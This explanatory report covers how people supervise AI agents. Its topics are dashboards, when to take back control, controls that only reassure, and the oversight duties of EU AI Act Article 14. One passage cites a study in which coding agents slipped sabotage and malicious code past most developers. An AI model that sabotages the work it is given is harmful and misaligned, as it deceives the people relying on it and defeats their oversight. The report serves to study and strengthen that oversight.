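A live display is one possible remedy for a supervisor who feels out of touch. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, built one for developers who run several coding agents at once. It combines a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard showing which agents have finished, are stuck or need an answer. Sixteen developers at the researchers' company each had 20 minutes for a small project with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes for another with an ordinary coding assistant. The researchers varied the order and which project each developer did with which tool.

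| What participants rated from 1 to 7 | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing when agents finished or needed them | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Having a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first two improvements were large and statistically significant, but the last two were not (p = .41 and p = .60). Participants also finished more tasks with ParallelPilot, an average of 5.7 out of six compared with 4.2. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest gain in control. Participants rated their own success in redirecting agents and did not have to review the code, so the study can't show whether their interventions improved the work.

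The interviews suggest why awareness improved so much more than control. Knowing that an agent is stuck doesn't tell a developer how to correct it, and an agent that looks busy may be taking the wrong approach. The dashboard also took over tedious tracking that had helped some developers keep the details in mind. One described this as "giving up my internal representation". Long and colleagues conclude that such tools need a quick way to get from the summary to the code and other evidence behind it.

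Showing supervisors more detail doesn't help if they don't read it. Several of the practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped the reasoning that agents displayed or gave up on it because there was too much. One said that following it closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user who benefits from it. Explicit warnings can also fail. Long and colleagues cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94% did not detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted malicious code despite a warning.

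### When to take the work back

A supervisor can also stop delegating for a while and direct the work herself. This should restore some of her sense of control, since participants in the aircraft simulation reported the most agency when they chose and entered the heading themselves. But if she took over every time something went wrong, she would lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision as a problem of weighing downsides over time. Their model has two modes. In the human-directed mode, a person decides what to do and how much effort to spend checking the AI's suggestions. In the autonomous mode, the AI decides, with only a small automatic safeguard.

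The model assumes that incidents cluster, as in the refund agents' bad runs, but here because each incident makes others more likely. At any moment,

incident rate = baseline rate + what each past incident still adds.

Each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. In an invented example, the baseline is 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident adds 0.4, which halves every hour. Just after three incidents in quick succession, the rate is 1.3 an hour. With no further incidents, it falls to 0.25 after three hours. In the researchers' simulation, checking reduces the part of the rate that comes from past incidents but leaves the baseline unchanged.

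The best policy maximises the value of the project's progress and final quality, minus operating costs and three penalties. Operating costs cover the work and the checking, and are higher under human direction than under autonomy. The risk penalty grows as the project's quality changes more erratically. Each handover adds a second penalty, and switching urgently adds a third.

Under the model's recommended policy, the need for a person to take over is more urgent after a cluster of incidents, even if the project seems to have recovered. As time passes without an incident, the person should check less and become readier to hand the work back. How long people should stay in charge depends heavily on the assumptions. When the AI began in charge, a person directed the work 46.4% of the time in the standard case. That share fell to 0.9% if past incidents added half as much risk, and rose to 73.6%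 if they added 50% more. People directed the work less when their time was more expensive. Higher handover fees led to fewer switches, so whoever started in charge tended to stay in charge.

Yan and colleagues tested this policy only in simulation, using software that learned when to switch control between the human and the AI. When the AI started in charge, the software scored −93.6 on average, compared with −98.1 when the AI stayed in charge throughout (higher is better). When the human started in charge, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 when the human stayed in charge throughout. These gains depend on the simulation's assumption that checking makes further incidents less likely.

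Real data support the narrower claim that past incidents help predict later ones. In two collections of agent records, models that took past incidents into account made better predictions than similar models that didn't. The first test used 78 coding sessions with 52 incidents, and the second used 9,017 decisions with 270 failures. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and many of the coding incident labels are provisional.

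The model also assumes that the human is reliable and learns of incidents promptly. A supervisor who overlooks most faults would think the period was quiet and hand the work back too early. One who has lost track of the work may also make poor decisions just after taking over, which a handover penalty represents only roughly. The policy sets how urgent a switch is, but not exactly when it happens. At a constant rate of six switches an hour, the average wait would be ten minutes, and the chance of switching within five would be only 39%. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model leaves out.

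### Controls that only reassure

Some controls may reassure a supervisor without letting her change anything that matters, such as a confirmation box that appears after a payment has gone through. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking for confirmation after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. A detailed activity log can also give false reassurance if the supervisor mistakes being able to see what happened for being able to prevent it.

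Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that observing agents can replace accountability if users have to verify actions when it is too late to intervene. They examined 63 public documents about agents (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation). Forty clearly described how agents use tools, and 37 described records of their actions. Only six made clear where a person or rule could stop an action, and only two explained how to recover from a wrong one. Shi and DiFranzo did not choose a representative sample, and products may have controls that public documents don't mention. Still, these documents tell a prospective buyer much more about what agents can do than about how to stop them or undo their mistakes.

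The reassurance a supervisor gets from a small power to adjust results, like the one Dietvorst and colleagues studied, benefits customers if it persuades her to keep agents that treat them well. But she may rely on that power and stop asking for a control that works. Her employer may also hold her responsible for decisions she couldn't change.

A primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, available in summary from the Social Science Research Council, lists four components of effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can do, sufficient observation, meaningful control and timely intervention. If any of these is missing, a control may reassure supervisors without making their oversight effective. The shop can partly test a pause button by having the supervisor press it at random moments and counting the refunds that still go out. If the agents take 15 seconds to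 stop, they will make about five more decisions after each press.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the summary in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

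These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. They start on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to other EU safety laws. An online shop's refund desk is probably not high-risk under these rules, but an agent that screens job applicants would be.

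Having a person approve every action may not be enough to give supervisors control. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this technically complies with Article 14 but defeats its purpose, and that pausing for approval before high-risk actions implements the article directly. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly argues that monitoring by someone with real power to intervene can protect people better than perfunctory approval.

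Baum and colleagues argue that oversight set up in advance is compatible with Article 14, and that providers may have to support it if intervening during a run isn't effective enough alone. Fixed permissions could therefore count towards compliance. Records also help, but *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) cautions that a log may satisfy part of the Act's separate duty to record events without supporting oversight.

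*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) states that oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and so can range from a later audit to approval in advance. It claims that no software for enforcing rules on agents as they run can yet choose the form of oversight case by case.

No single arrangement in the table provides all five abilities. Fixed permissions limit an agent but don't help anyone interpret its output. A live display may help with interpretation but gives no power to override. Requiring approval for every action provides that power but may encourage the automation bias that overseers are supposed to guard against. The most promising combination is approval of risky actions, enough delay for a proper review, a stop control that works in time, and trained overseers with time to use these controls. This judgement is based on researchers' readings of the Act, which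 courts have had little occasion to test because the duties have not started.

Article 14 concerns what overseers can do, so a company can't meet it by showing that its overseers feel in control. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that a regulator can't verify an ability to override any better than a client can, so the article may be hard to enforce. A company could provide some evidence of that ability by running the earlier test on random pending decisions and publishing its overseers' success rate.
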